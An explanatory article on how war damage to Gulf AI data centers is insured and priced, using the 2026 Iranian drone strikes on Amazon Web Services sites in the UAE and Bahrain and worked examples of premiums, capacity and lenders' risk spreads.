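# War risk premiums and insurance for Gulf AI data centers after the 2026 strikes on Amazon

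## How war damage to a data center is insured, and what a risk premium is

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software for customers. Those built for artificial intelligence hold so many expensive chips that one site can cost billions of dollars. Owners insure them against fire, flood and breakdown, much as they would a factory, but these policies almost always exclude war. The exclusion became a practical problem in the Gulf in March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm. Iran was striking targets across the region in response to the bombing campaign that the United States and Israel had begun against it at the end of February.

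Later in March Steve Witkoff, the US special envoy to the Middle East and a property developer, told investors in Miami that the Gulf carried a "risk premium" because its data centers and other infrastructure might be "blown up". The only known source for the remark is an opinion column in the news outlet Semafor by Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University's law school and writes about sovereign wealth funds. The column quotes only those two phrases, without their context.

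The occasion was the FII Priority summit, a conference backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. The organiser's report, FII Institute's *Capital in Motion* (2026), counts 1,707 attendees from 25 to 27 March. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Trump urges Saudi Arabia to join Abraham Accords*, described a meeting meant for deals between Gulf and US companies, held while Iran was attacking Gulf energy sites and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz had all but stopped. Saudi officials on stage barely mentioned the war, according to a separate Semafor news report. Witkoff spoke on the last day. Jewish Insider's long account of his session, *Steve Witkoff draws equivalence between Israeli hostages and Palestinian security prisoners* (2026), covers Gaza, uranium enrichment and the hope of a deal with Tehran, but does not mention data centers. The organiser's report also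 lists him among the guests of its television channel, so he may have made the remark in an interview and not on stage.

Witkoff had made the same argument at more length a year before the strikes. In *Transcript of Steve Witkoff’s Interview on The Tucker Carlson Show* (Pangambam, 2025), he said that Gulf states want a defense treaty with the United States mainly so that banks will lend there. A bank "has to underwrite war risk", he said, so it must ask whether the Houthis, the Iran-aligned movement in Yemen, might fire a missile and "destroy that AI data center that you just bought for $200 billion". Governments that cannot borrow have to build out of oil income alone, so they can build less.

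He exaggerated when he added that "you can't borrow money in those countries". Fortune (2026) reported that Gulf governments and companies raised billions of dollars in bonds even in the months after the strikes. He made a sounder, narrower point that a lender whose main security is one building has to consider whether somebody might destroy it and whether an insurer would then pay.

### What the ordinary policies leave out

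Suppose a company builds a data center in the Gulf that would cost $1 billion to replace: $350 million for the building, power supply and cooling, and $650 million for servers and network equipment. (These figures are invented.) Insurers call the full $1 billion the site's total insured value, even when nobody will sell cover for all of it.

During building work, the owner or main contractor carries construction cover, which pays for physical damage to the unfinished works and to materials on site. Buyers can add delay in start-up cover, which replaces income lost when damage such as a fire postpones the opening. Construction cover ends around handover, when an operating property policy takes over. Most large property policies are "all risks", meaning the insurer pays for any accidental physical damage unless a clause excludes the cause.

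Business interruption cover, which goes with the property policy, replaces income that the owner loses during repairs. It starts after a waiting period and runs up to a maximum length, often one or two years. If the invented data center earns $20 million a month and repairs take ten months, the lost income comes to $200 million, a fifth of the value of the site. But the insurer normally pays for lost income only if the property policy covers the cause of the physical damage, so an exclusion that rules out a claim for the building also rules out one for the income. A strike on a power station or a cable can also stop a cloud company's servers without damaging anything the company owns. To cover that loss, the company needs a policy extension for damage at suppliers, which is subject to the same exclusions.

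Construction, property and business interruption insurance all normally exclude war. NMA 464, a standard London clause from 1938, excludes loss caused directly or indirectly by "war, invasion, acts of foreign enemies, hostilities (whether war be declared or not)". It also excludes loss from civil war, rebellion, revolution, insurrection, military or usurped power, and seizure or destruction on a government's orders. Because the clause covers indirect loss, if an air defense battery shoots down a drone and the wreckage sets fire to a data center, the insurer can still treat the fire as a consequence of hostilities. The clause applies even if war has not been declared, so the official name for a conflict makes almost no difference. Miami Herald's *In Miami Beach, Trump defends Iran War dragging into a fifth week* (2026) reports that President Trump told a Miami conference that people should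 call the conflict with Iran a "military operation" and not a war. An insurer with the 1938 clause in its policy can exclude the damage as a result of "hostilities" under either name.

The clause dates from 1937, when British insurers agreed among themselves to stop covering war damage on land. The bombing of Spanish cities had shown them that one air campaign could wreck thousands of insured buildings in a few nights. They continued to cover ships and cargo at sea, where ships were lost one at a time. During the Second World War, the British state had to insure buildings itself.

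### War, terrorism, sabotage: why the label decides who pays

Political violence insurance is a separate policy that fills the gap, and buyers choose how much it covers. The narrowest version covers terrorism and sabotage. Wider versions add riots and civil commotion, then rebellions and coups, and the widest adds civil war and war between states. An owner with the narrowest version is insured if a militant cell plants a bomb but not if a foreign army launches a drone, even if the damage is identical.

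London's standard terrorism wording defines terrorism as an act by a person or group, alone or in connection with an organisation, for political, religious or ideological purposes. It defines sabotage as a subversive act for the same purposes, such as wrecking the cooling system from inside. War depends on the actor: insurers and courts have generally taken it to mean force between states, or between bodies that govern territory as states do. Take a fire that does $150 million of damage in the invented data center:

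| What starts the fire | Usual label | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty battery | Accident | The property insurer |
| A dismissed technician with a private grudge | Malicious damage | Usually the property insurer |
| A militant cell's bomb | Terrorism | The political violence insurer, even under the narrowest version |
| A drone from a state's armed forces | War | The political violence insurer, but only if the policy includes war |
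| A drone from a militia that a state arms | Open to dispute | Depends on whose act it was |

Courts have had to decide cases like the one in the last row. In 1970 members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine hijacked a Pan American airliner, flew it to Cairo and blew it up. The airline's ordinary insurers refused to pay, arguing that this was war or something close to it. A US appeals court ruled against them in 1974 because the group was neither a government nor acting for one. In 2019 another US appeals court reached a similar result in the case of a television company that had moved a production out of Jerusalem because of Hamas rocket fire in 2014. The insurer argued that the rocket fire was war, but the court held that in insurance "war" means hostilities between sovereign or near-sovereign powers. On that reasoning, an open attack by Iran's armed forces would clearly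 be war, but it is harder to tell whether an attack by an Iraqi militia with Iranian drones would be.

After the attacks of September 2001, London insurers introduced a clause that excludes both war and terrorism from a policy and makes the policyholder prove that the exclusion does not apply. A property insurer with that clause has no reason to dispute whether an attack was war or terrorism, because it pays for neither. The distinction still matters to an owner who bought terrorism cover alone, since that policy does not pay if the attack was war. Buying terrorism and war cover from the same insurers in one policy avoids most of these disputes but costs more.

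### Political risk insurance

Political risk insurance protects an investment or a loan, not a building as such. It usually covers expropriation, a government's refusal to let money leave the country, and a state's breach of its contracts. It often covers political violence too, so it overlaps with the similarly named political violence insurance, and the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose investors put $300 million into the hypothetical data center and banks lend the other $700 million. If the host government takes over the site without damaging it, a political violence policy pays nothing, but political risk insurance would compensate the investors for their stake. Political risk insurance would also apply if the central bank stopped the company from converting local income into dollars to repay its lenders. If a drone burns the building down, the political violence insurer pays for repairs,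 and the banks usually insist that the money go to them first. A political risk policy might also pay, but typically for the investors' loss on their shares or the banks' unpaid installments, and only within the policy's terms.

The contracts also differ in length. Political violence policies mostly run for a year, so insurers can change the price or decline to renew when the policy ends. Political risk policies can run for ten years or more, which suits a lender whose loan lasts that long. With annual policies, a bank would need nine renewals to cover a ten-year loan.

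### Who sells the cover

Large commercial insurers sell construction, property and business interruption policies. Gulf states generally require a locally licensed insurer to issue the policy, but on a site worth $1 billion that insurer passes most of the risk to insurers abroad. Political violence insurance comes from specialists, many of them at Lloyd's of London. Lloyd's is a marketplace where investors fund groups called syndicates, and each syndicate's underwriters decide which risks it takes. The same market sells political risk insurance, competing with private companies and with public bodies such as the World Bank's Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency and the US International Development Finance Corporation.

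Buyers reach these insurers through brokers. A broker acts for the owner, negotiates price and wording with a lead underwriter, and then finds other insurers to take the remaining shares of the policy. An insurer that takes 15% of a $250 million policy can lose at most $37.5 million on it. Brokers know better than anyone what cover costs in a given week, and many of the prices in the press come from them, but they also earn their living by selling it. A quote is weaker evidence of the price than a policy an owner bought, because it shows only what someone was willing to offer.

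Insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers. The company with the $37.5 million share might keep $7.5 million and pass on $30 million. Without reinsurance it could offer only a fraction of the cover, because a single large loss might use up its capital. Reinsurers therefore have a great deal of influence over the market, even though they never deal with the customers. If they exclude war in the Gulf from their contracts at the next renewal, the insurer has to carry all $37.5 million alone or cut its share to closer to $7.5 million. Owners then find less cover on offer, even if no insurer has changed its view of their particular sites.

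### Limits, rates and sums at risk

The limit is the most a policy will pay. Suppose the owner of the invented data center, which has a total insured value of $1 billion, buys a limit of $250 million. If a strike does $150 million of damage, the policy covers all of it except the deductible, which the owner always pays. If a strike destroys the site, the owner is left with $750 million of uninsured losses. The rate on line is the annual premium divided by the limit, so if the insurers charge $5 million for the year, it is 5 ÷ 250, or 2%. The same premium is only 0.5% of the total insured value. Reports often give a percentage without specifying what it is a percentage of, and in this case the two percentages differ by a factor of four.

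Capacity is the most that all insurers together will cover on one site or in one area. If they stop at $400 million for this site, the remaining $600 million cannot be insured at any price. An owner facing a doubled rate can pay more to stay covered, but a halving of capacity leaves part of the site uninsured.

What mostly holds capacity down is accumulation, the sum that an insurer could lose at once because one event touches many of its policies. Imagine an insurer with a $40 million share in each of five data centers around one city, and let each site have a 2% chance of total loss in a year. The expected loss is the average over many years:

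5 × 2% × $40 million = $4 million a year.

If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing three or more in the same year is about 1 in 13,000. The insurer can reasonably hold $80 million in reserve, enough for two. Now suppose that one barrage would destroy all five or none. The expected loss is still $4 million a year. But the insurer now has a 2% chance of losing $200 million, and needs $200 million behind the promise. If its shareholders want 8% a year for leaving capital exposed in this way, the premium it needs, before expenses, is:

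- for independent sites, $4 million + 8% of $80 million = $10.4 million, a rate on line of 5.2%;
- for sites that fall together, $4 million + 8% of $200 million = $20 million, a rate on line of 10%.

The price nearly doubles even though no data center has become more likely to be damaged. An underwriter who learned in March 2026 that a single campaign could damage sites in two countries had a reason to charge more, even if their estimate of the danger to each site hadn't changed. A 10% rate on line therefore doesn't mean that the underwriter expects one site in ten to be destroyed.

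### Two meanings of "premium"

That calculation concerns an insurance premium, which is the price of a policy. Witkoff was speaking to investors, who use "risk premium" to mean the extra return that they or their lenders demand for bearing a risk, whether or not an insurer is involved.

Suppose safe government bonds pay 4% a year and a bank asks 7% to lend against the data center. The difference of three percentage points, called the spread, comes to $21 million a year on the $700 million loan. Part of the spread covers the loss the bank expects. If the bank puts the chance of destruction at 1.5% a year and assumes it would recover nothing, it needs about 1.5 points to earn as much, on average, as it would from government bonds. The other 1.5 points compensate the bank for uncertainty, because its estimate may be wrong and a loss would probably come in the same week as losses on its other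 loans in the region. Many economists use "risk premium" only for this second part, but in business it ordinarily means the whole spread.

A more optimistic but more nervous bank might put the chance at 0.5%, want 2.5 points for uncertainty, and ask for the same 7%. An outsider sees only the 7%. If the rate then rises to 8%, the banks may think an attack is more likely, or they may just be less willing to lend in the region. The rise may also have nothing to do with war, because the spread also compensates banks for the risk that the tenant fails or that the chips lose their value early.

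Counting past strikes is little help in separating expected losses from the risk premium. Winston Ma counts three of the Gulf's 233 data centers, or 1.3%, as affected by the drones, and takes this as a sign of resilience. If a war like this came every year, the average site would face a 1.3% annual chance of damage. If it came once a decade, the chance would be 0.13%. For a $1 billion site, the expected loss would be $13 million a year in the first case and $1.3 million in the second, under the worst-case assumption that every hit destroys the site. Nobody knows which frequency is right, and the risk varies by site because attackers choose their targets. The analyst Justin Alexander told Fitzgerald that "you can launch a cheap drone and knock out expensive data centres", and by that logic the most expensive sites are most at risk. An underwriter or lender who charges well above the historical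 average loss is therefore not necessarily overcharging.

The two kinds of premium are linked because insuring a risk reduces the extra return that lenders and investors require for bearing it. If the owner could insure the full $1 billion against war at 2%, it would pay $20 million a year, and its bank could drop most of the war component from the interest rate. If only $250 million of cover were available, the bank might lend that much on easy terms and treat the rest as exposed to war risk, or ask the owner's shareholders or a government to guarantee the rest. Whoever bears the risk on the uninsured $750 million will want to be paid for it unless they have other reasons to build.

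Bond markets give some idea of how much the investors' premium can vary. Jason Ma (2026) reported in *‘Capital is a coward’* that elevated risk would persist in global markets. By the end of June, the extra yield on investment-grade Gulf bonds over US Treasury bonds was back at its pre-war level, according to Fortune, which credited the governments' large reserves and hopes that the war would do issuers no lasting harm. The spread on the region's speculative-grade sukuk, bonds that comply with Islamic law, was still wider than before the war. One would expect this difference if investors were relying on rich governments rather than on a belief that the missiles had stopped. Abu Dhabi pays its bondholders out of the state's whole income, which the loss of a server hall would hardly change. A lender with a claim on the server hall alone lacks that protection, so the recovery in government bonds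 is little guide to what that lender would charge.

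## Amazon's damaged data centers in the UAE and Bahrain: what was lost and who paid

The strikes on Amazon are almost the only precedent for a lender assessing a single server hall in the Gulf. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data center in the UAE caught fire and lost power. AWS at first said only that "objects" had caused "fire and sparks", according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

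Late on Monday 2 March, AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centers in the UAE and that another drone had come down close enough to a third, in Bahrain, to damage it. The company expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). 404 Media reported that AWS told customers to rebuild their systems from backups in other parts of the world, "ideally in Europe".

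*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. The Corps is part of Iran's armed forces, so the strikes counted as war for insurance purposes, and terrorism cover alone would not have paid.

Around the start of April, the Financial Times reported that a further Iranian strike had damaged Amazon's cloud business in Bahrain. Earlier that day, the country's interior ministry had said that crews were fighting a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack, but it did not immediately name the company. Yahoo Finance's *Amazon's cloud business in Bahrain damaged in Iran strike, FT reports* adds that the Revolutionary Guards had threatened US companies in the region, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, the day before. Satellite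 images showed damage in Bahrain in July.

On 15 September AWS told customers that it could not restore access to its Bahrain facilities or to one of its three availability zones in the UAE. An availability zone is one or more data centers that a cloud company runs separately so that other zones can take over if it fails. *Amazon’s AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored* (Dalatey, 2026) reported that AWS was still trying to recover resources in "the other two affected zones" in the UAE. In early March AWS had described only two of the three as significantly impaired.

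The September notice also implies that at least four data centers were damaged, rather than the three that press reports counted in March. AWS now says that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones. Zones do not share buildings, so at least two data centers there must have been damaged, in addition to the two in the UAE. Winston Ma used the March count to calculate that 1.3% of the Gulf's data centers were damaged. With the higher count, the share is at least 1.7% of his total of 233.

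AWS said in September that it was replacing the equipment and would give an update on restoring services "in the coming months". That notice is the latest known account of the sites as of early December 2026.

### Why the backups failed

The drones damaged parts of the buildings and cut power to the servers. In some places, the water used to put out the fires ruined equipment that the blast had missed. A war exclusion that extends to indirect loss applies to this water damage as well as the fire damage.

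AWS groups its zones into regions, including one in Bahrain that opened in 2019 and one in the UAE that opened in 2022. Zones within a region have separate power and are some miles apart, but usually no more than about 60, because data has to travel between them almost instantly. Services commonly keep three copies of a customer's data, one per zone, and accept a change only when two of the copies have recorded it. If one zone fails, the other two keep the service running and customers may not notice. If two fail, the service can't confirm that the remaining copy is up to date, so it stops accepting changes.

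This works very well against ordinary faults. Suppose that each zone is out of action 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least two of three zones are down at any given moment is roughly

3 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000003,

which comes to a minute and a half a year. The sum is only valid if a fault in one zone says nothing about the next. A flood or a transformer fire more or less satisfies that condition. An attacker with a list of addresses and drones that fly hundreds of miles does not. This is the same difficulty that insurers have with accumulation: the engineers had spread the risk across buildings, and one campaign put it back together. AWS conceded as much in September, when it said that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

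It helped customers that Bahrain's zones did not all fail at once. After the first zone was damaged in March, AWS began advising customers to move their work to other regions, and most did, according to Dalatey. In the September notice, AWS said most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or by copying data they could still reach.

Some cloud products, such as the virtual disk attached to a rented server, exist in a single zone unless the customer pays for a copy in another. In the UAE, data held "exclusively" in the destroyed zone, which AWS calls mec1-az2, is beyond recovery. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) described permanent losses in both countries. A company that had copied its UAE data to Bahrain still had both copies within range of the same attacker. Europe was safer, but national rules on where data may be stored can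 stop banks and public bodies from sending it there.

### Four losses, two figures

The strikes caused at least four separate losses, borne by different people. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company's report to US regulators for January to March, includes a charge for one loss without giving the amount. Forbes published an estimate for another. Nobody has published a total for the other two.

| Loss | Who bears it before any insurance | Published figure |
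|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power equipment and servers | Amazon, or a landlord where Amazon rents the building | An unstated part of a $447 million expense line |
| Amazon's income while the sites are closed | Amazon | None |
| Credits to AWS customers | Amazon | About $150 million, from Forbes |
| Customers' lost data, lost business and moving costs | The customers | None |

The $447 million is the total for "other operating expense (income), net". Amazon wrote that this line consisted mainly of charges for the damaged Middle East data centers, write-downs of other assets, and the gradual writing-off of intangible assets such as acquired patents. So the charge for the drone damage was less than $447 million, unless gains elsewhere in the line offset a bigger one. The same line was $308 million a year earlier. The $139 million increase would equal the cost of the strikes only if the other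 items had stayed the same, and Amazon does not say that they did.

Even an exact charge would be a poor measure of the cost of rebuilding, because accountants write off only an asset's remaining book value after depreciation. If a drone destroys servers that cost $100 million three years into a planned five-year life, the books show a loss of $40 million. If equivalent servers now cost $120 million, the owner has to spend three times the reported loss, and that spending appears in the accounts as new investment, which readers can't distinguish from ordinary expansion. An insurance policy that pays replacement cost would use the $120 million, so insurers and accountants can report very different losses for the same damage. Bahrain's oldest equipment could have been nearly seven years old when the drones struck.

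The filing covers a period that ended on 31 March, so it does not include any later costs from the Bahrain strike that the Financial Times reported around the start of April or from the September decision to give up on several zones.

Lost income is harder still to estimate, because Amazon publishes AWS sales only as a worldwide total, without separate figures for Bahrain or the UAE. The loss is not visible in that total. AWS sales rose 28% in the first quarter from a year earlier. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that growth reached 39.3% in the third quarter, the fastest in nearly five years, bringing sales to $46 billion.

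Amazon kept part of the income, because a Bahraini customer that moves to an AWS region in Europe still pays AWS. An insurer assessing a business interruption claim would deduct whatever the owner earned from the same customers at its other sites. These moves still cost Amazon potential revenue, since cloud capacity was scarce in 2026 and AWS can't rent a server in Frankfurt to someone else while a customer from Bahrain is using it. An owner with only one data center can't move its customers to another site, so it loses all of the income.

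FXStreet (2026) reported that Amazon's shares fell about 0.8% on the Monday and opened 2% lower on the Tuesday, after the company had confirmed the damage. The main US indexes opened more than 2% lower that same morning, so there is no sign that investors marked Amazon down separately. Amazon (2026) did not mention the data centers in its first-quarter results at the end of April, either among the dozens of highlights or in the forecast for the next quarter.

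### The $150 million figure

The best-known figure for Amazon's loss, $150 million, is the reported cost of credits that reduced customers' bills. Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* presents it in the headline as a loss that insurance did not cover. The article itself credits Forbes with the report that the strikes forced Amazon to issue the credits, which "reportedly" cost about $150 million. The figure therefore leaves out the buildings, the servers and the customers' own losses.

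The only evidence about insurance is a quotation from Tom Harper, a data center insurance specialist at the broker Gallagher. He told Forbes that "typically, a policy excludes war", so damage in an active war would not be covered. This is a fair description of ordinary property insurance, but nothing in the quotation suggests that Harper had seen Amazon's policy. Moneywise turns his general remark into the flat statement that "insurance didn't cover the damage". Neither the quotation nor the credits show that Amazon had a $150 million uninsured loss, though a reader who sees them together is likely to infer one.

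The war exclusion may have made no difference to the credits, because a property policy might not have covered them even after an ordinary fire. A credit might count as lost income under business interruption cover, but insurers often exclude penalties and refunds the policyholder owes under its contracts. Amazon may not have owed the credits at all. Cloud contracts commonly promise credits when a service falls below a stated standard, but make an exception for events beyond the provider's control, such as war. If AWS's contracts follow that pattern, Amazon gave some of the $150 million voluntarily to keep customers, and insurers don't cover voluntary credits.

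The credits and the damage charge are probably separate sums, because companies normally deduct credits from sales, while Amazon recorded the damaged data centers under operating expenses. Forbes's $150 million estimate of the credits is close to the $139 million rise in that expense line, but this is most likely a coincidence, and neither figure should be taken as confirming the other. Amazon gives no figure for credits in its explanations of first-quarter sales and expenses, so Forbes is the only source for the estimate.

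The $150 million figure for credits may not be accurate, but it is small for AWS. AWS took in $37.6 billion in the first quarter, or about $418 million a day, so the credits would equal less than nine hours of sales.

### What Amazon has disclosed about its insurance

Amazon's insurance cover for the Gulf sites is unknown. In its first-quarter filing, Amazon lists as a risk interruptions to its computer systems from many causes, including "terrorist attacks and armed hostilities", and warns that "our insurance may not provide sufficient coverage to compensate for related losses". Companies include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one doesn't show whether Amazon's insurance fell short in Bahrain.

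Amazon also mentions "self-insurance liabilities" in the filing, which are sums a company sets aside for claims it expects to pay itself. At a large employer, these typically cover claims such as injuries to warehouse workers and road accidents. The phrase confirms that Amazon keeps some risks uninsured, but it is not enough to conclude that these include damage to data centers in a war zone.

Amazon's description of the $447 million line mentions no insurance recovery. Under US accounting rules, a company that has booked a loss can also book the expected insurance money, up to the amount of the loss, once payment is probable. The omission is only weak evidence that Amazon expected no payment, because the accounts closed a month after the first strikes and a disputed claim can take years. Amazon also reports the line as a net figure, so it might not have mentioned a small recovery.

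These disclosures fit three possible arrangements. Amazon may have had only ordinary property insurance, whose war exclusion left it with nothing. It may have bought separate political violence cover that included war and paid some or all of the repair bill, depending on the limit. Or it may have decided years ago that insuring such sites was poor value, and bought nothing. For a company of Amazon's size, the third is at least as plausible as the first, which the widely repeated account assumes.

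### Why Amazon can carry the loss itself

A buyer who could easily survive a loss gets little for the part of the premium above the insurers' expected losses. Suppose the data center from the earlier examples, which would cost $1 billion to replace, has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a year, and insurers offer to cover all of it for $20 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so an owner who declines the cover saves $10 million a year on average, but must be able to pay $1 billion if the data center is destroyed.

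Amazon can absorb the loss of a data center. It held $143 billion in cash and securities at the end of March. Third-quarter results from Amazon (2026) show operating income of $28.1 billion, so losing a $1 billion site would take less than 4% of one quarter's operating income. The $447 million expense line, which also includes other costs, equals about a day and a half of operating income.

Amazon's sites are also spread out. AWS had $223 billion of property and equipment around the world at the end of March. Its Gulf sites could fail together, as those in Bahrain and the UAE did, but a war there would not endanger its much larger holdings elsewhere, such as servers in Oregon. Amazon can in effect insure itself by spreading the risk across all its data centers, without paying an insurer's profit margin.

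AWS added $41.5 billion of property and equipment in the first quarter, so it can divert servers and transformers from existing orders to a damaged site. A smaller owner would have to wait for chips even after a full insurance payout.

Another company might own the same $1 billion site and nothing else, having raised $300 million from investors and borrowed $700 million from banks at 7%. If a drone destroys the site and no insurer pays, the investors lose their $300 million. The company still owes the banks $700 million, plus $49 million a year in interest, and it has no income. For this owner the $20 million premium is worth paying even though it is twice the expected loss, because an uninsured loss would bankrupt it. In practice, its banks would refuse to lend without cover.

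Amazon's lenders make no such demand about any one building because they rely on the whole company's income. Amazon issued €14.5 billion of bonds in March 2026, the same month it lost the use of data centers in two countries. A single project can't borrow on those terms unless a guarantor with comparable financial strength backs the debt.

Self-insurance at this scale has limits. Amazon planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, largely in AI data centers, and over the twelve months to September it spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in, according to D'Innocenzio. It therefore has less spare cash each year than profit, and its sites are getting bigger. If a single AI campus holding $10 billion of its equipment burned down, the loss would be more than a third of a quarter's operating income. Amazon would survive that, but it would have a much stronger reason to look into the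 price of war cover.

Amazon leases some of its data centers from other companies. When a leased building is damaged, the landlord bears the cost of the structural damage and the tenant bears the loss of the servers. A landlord with one or two properties can therefore face ruin even if its tenant is as rich as Amazon. The lease determines whether the tenant must keep paying rent for a wrecked building.

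### Could a bank claim for the outage?

Customers are in a weaker position than Amazon, and the largest losses may be in the fourth row of the table. The outages in March disrupted some banking operations, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. A hypothetical Dubai bank whose payment systems ran in the UAE region would lose $5 million if it was offline for four days, lost $750,000 in fee income each day, and spent another $2 million moving its systems to Europe.

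The bank would look first at its contract with the cloud provider. A service credit is normally a share of the monthly bill, so a bank that pays $300,000 a month can expect about $300,000 at most. Suing for the rest is unlikely to succeed, because cloud contracts usually cap the provider's liability and exclude lost profits, and a drone strike is a good example of an event outside the provider's control.

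Its own property policy is the next place to look. Nothing happened to the bank's offices, so it needs the extension for damage at suppliers, known as contingent business interruption cover. McGuireWoods, a law firm that represents policyholders in disputes with insurers, treats this extension and the related cover for interrupted services as the main routes to payment when a conflict damages somebody else's property. The claim would have to get past several conditions:

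- The supplier's property must have suffered physical damage. The drones plainly did that.
- The policy must count the cloud company as a supplier. Some policies name the suppliers they cover, and others cover only those who deal with the policyholder directly.
- The outage must outlast the waiting period. With a wait of three days, only the fourth day counts, which cuts the bank's claim for lost income from $3 million to $750,000.
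- No exclusion may apply to the cause of the damage.

Lawyers disagree most over the second condition. McGuireWoods gives the example of a mine that damages an oil tanker, leaving power stations short of fuel and shutting down a data center. Insurers tend to reply that the tanker is too remote from the policyholder. McGuireWoods, which is paid to make such arguments, says that limiting the cover to direct relationships could make it worthless because modern supply chains are so interconnected. The argument matters little to a bank that rents servers directly from AWS, because AWS is a direct supplier on any reading, but it matters more to a bank that buys its payment software from a small firm that runs on AWS.

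Most claims fail on the fourth condition. If the bank's policy excludes war at its own offices, the extension normally excludes war at Amazon's data center too. McGuireWoods advises clients to look for gaps in war exclusions and for clauses that restore part of the cover. It sees the best chance of recovery in state-backed cyberattacks, where the insurer may struggle to prove who was responsible. That argument doesn't help here because the Revolutionary Guard Corps announced that it had sent the drones.

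Many cyber insurance policies pay when a technology supplier has an outage, but they are written for hacking and software failures and commonly exclude outages that begin with physical damage to buildings or power supplies. Since 2023, Lloyd's has also required its insurers to exclude war from stand-alone cyber policies. Property insurance often values lost data at the cost of copying it from a backup, but a customer whose only copy was in mec1-az2 has no backup.

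So the bank probably recovers its $300,000 credit at most and bears the other $4.7 million. To recover more, it would have needed political violence insurance that included war and extended to damage at its cloud provider's sites. Insurers are wary of selling that because one drone could produce claims from hundreds of businesses at once. Cloud companies generally keep the addresses of their data centers confidential, so an underwriter can't easily tell how many of its customers depend on the same building. Where its regulator allows it, a bank can protect itself more cheaply by keeping a second copy of its systems outside drone range.

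## The price of war cover on land after March 2026

By early April 2026, war cover for a Gulf data center cost about twenty times as much as before the war, and the owner of a large site could insure only a small part of it. These figures come from Joe Peiser, head of risk capital at Aon, one of the world's largest insurance brokers, whom Hoffman (2026) quoted on 2 April in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*. Peiser said the annual price of $100 million of cover against war and terrorism had risen from $250,000 before the fighting to $5 million. Developers could previously buy up to $3 billion of cover for one data center. "Today the max we could probably do is $100 million," he said.

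| | Before the war | Early April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual premium for $100 million of cover | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Rate on line | 0.25% | 5% |
| Most cover for one data center | $3 billion | About $100 million |
| Annual premium for that maximum, at a flat rate | $7.5 million | $5 million |
| Uninsured part of a $1 billion site | None | $900 million |

Peiser gave the premiums and the maximums, and the other rows are calculated from them. The $7.5 million is probably too high, because insurers usually charge less for the top part of a large policy, which only a very large loss would reach. Even so, the owner of a $1 billion data center could once insure all of it against war for roughly $2.5 million a year. In April, the same owner would have paid about $5 million for $100 million of cover.

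This account comes from one broker and describes offers rather than a policy that a named data center bought. Brokers gain from reports of scarce cover, but Aon's clients could compare the figures with their own quotes, which limits how far Peiser could exaggerate.

Hoffman gives the price for Gulf property in general, including hotels and energy plants, and only the maximum is specific to data centers. Two days earlier, Iran's Revolutionary Guards had called the Middle East facilities of 18 US companies "legitimate targets". An underwriter could reasonably have asked one of those companies for more than 5%.

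### Other evidence on the price

A second estimate appeared on the same day. Business Insurance's *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (2026) reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that S&P Global Ratings estimated the cost of war insurance for Gulf real estate at 6% to 8% of the property's value, up from well below 1% in peacetime.

S&P's percentage is a share of the property's value, while Aon's is a share of the limit. For a $60 million hotel that its owner can insure in full, the value and the limit are the same, and S&P's range is a little above Aon's 5%. For a $1 billion data center, Aon's $5 million premium is only 0.5% of the site's value, but it buys only $100 million of cover. S&P's range would put the premium for the same site at $60 million to $80 million a year, for full cover that nobody was offering. The two estimates are therefore compatible if S&P was describing ordinary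 buildings.

Peiser's pre-war maximum also has support. Wells (2026), in *Continued Middle East conflict drives ‘new equilibrium’ in terrorism and political violence*, quoted Fergus Critchley of the broker WTW, who put pre-war capacity at about $3.5 billion for war and $5 billion for terrorism. Critchley said in late March that capacity had shrunk materially only in the Middle East and North Africa. The broker Marsh described the market for terrorism cover as stable that month, with $1 billion to $4 billion typically available per site, depending on the location, according to Insurance Business' *Middle East conflict puts terrorism insurance accumulation risk in the spotlight*.

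The price rose twentyfold partly because the cover had been underpriced. Lockton's *Political Violence & War Coverage*, a broker's note for clients, reports that new insurers had entered the market before the war and made it more competitive. The earlier price of 0.25% was low for a region where drones had already hit Saudi oil plants in 2019 and Abu Dhabi in 2022.

### What a 5% rate implies

If premiums paid for nothing except claims, and every claim used up the whole limit, a rate of 0.25% would imply one such loss every 400 years. A rate of 5% would imply one every 20 years. The underwriters' real estimates must have been lower, because a premium also has to cover costs and profit. Suppose an insurer splits the $5 million like this (the shares are invented, but not unusual):

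- $1.5 million, or 30%, goes on brokers' commission, staff and other expenses;
- $1.6 million gives shareholders an 8% return on $20 million of capital that the insurer holds against the policy;
- $1.9 million is left for claims.

The implied chance of a full-limit loss is then 1.9% a year, or about once in 53 years. An underwriter who distrusts that estimate might want another $900,000 of the premium in case it is too low. That leaves $1 million for expected claims, which lowers the best estimate to one full-limit loss in 100 years. The same $5 million premium is therefore consistent with anything from one such loss in 20 years to one in 100, depending on assumptions that insurers do not publish.

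The $1.6 million for shareholders is more than six times the entire pre-war premium. So insurers must have held very little capital against a policy like this before the war, presumably because they did not expect many Gulf sites to suffer losses in the same year.

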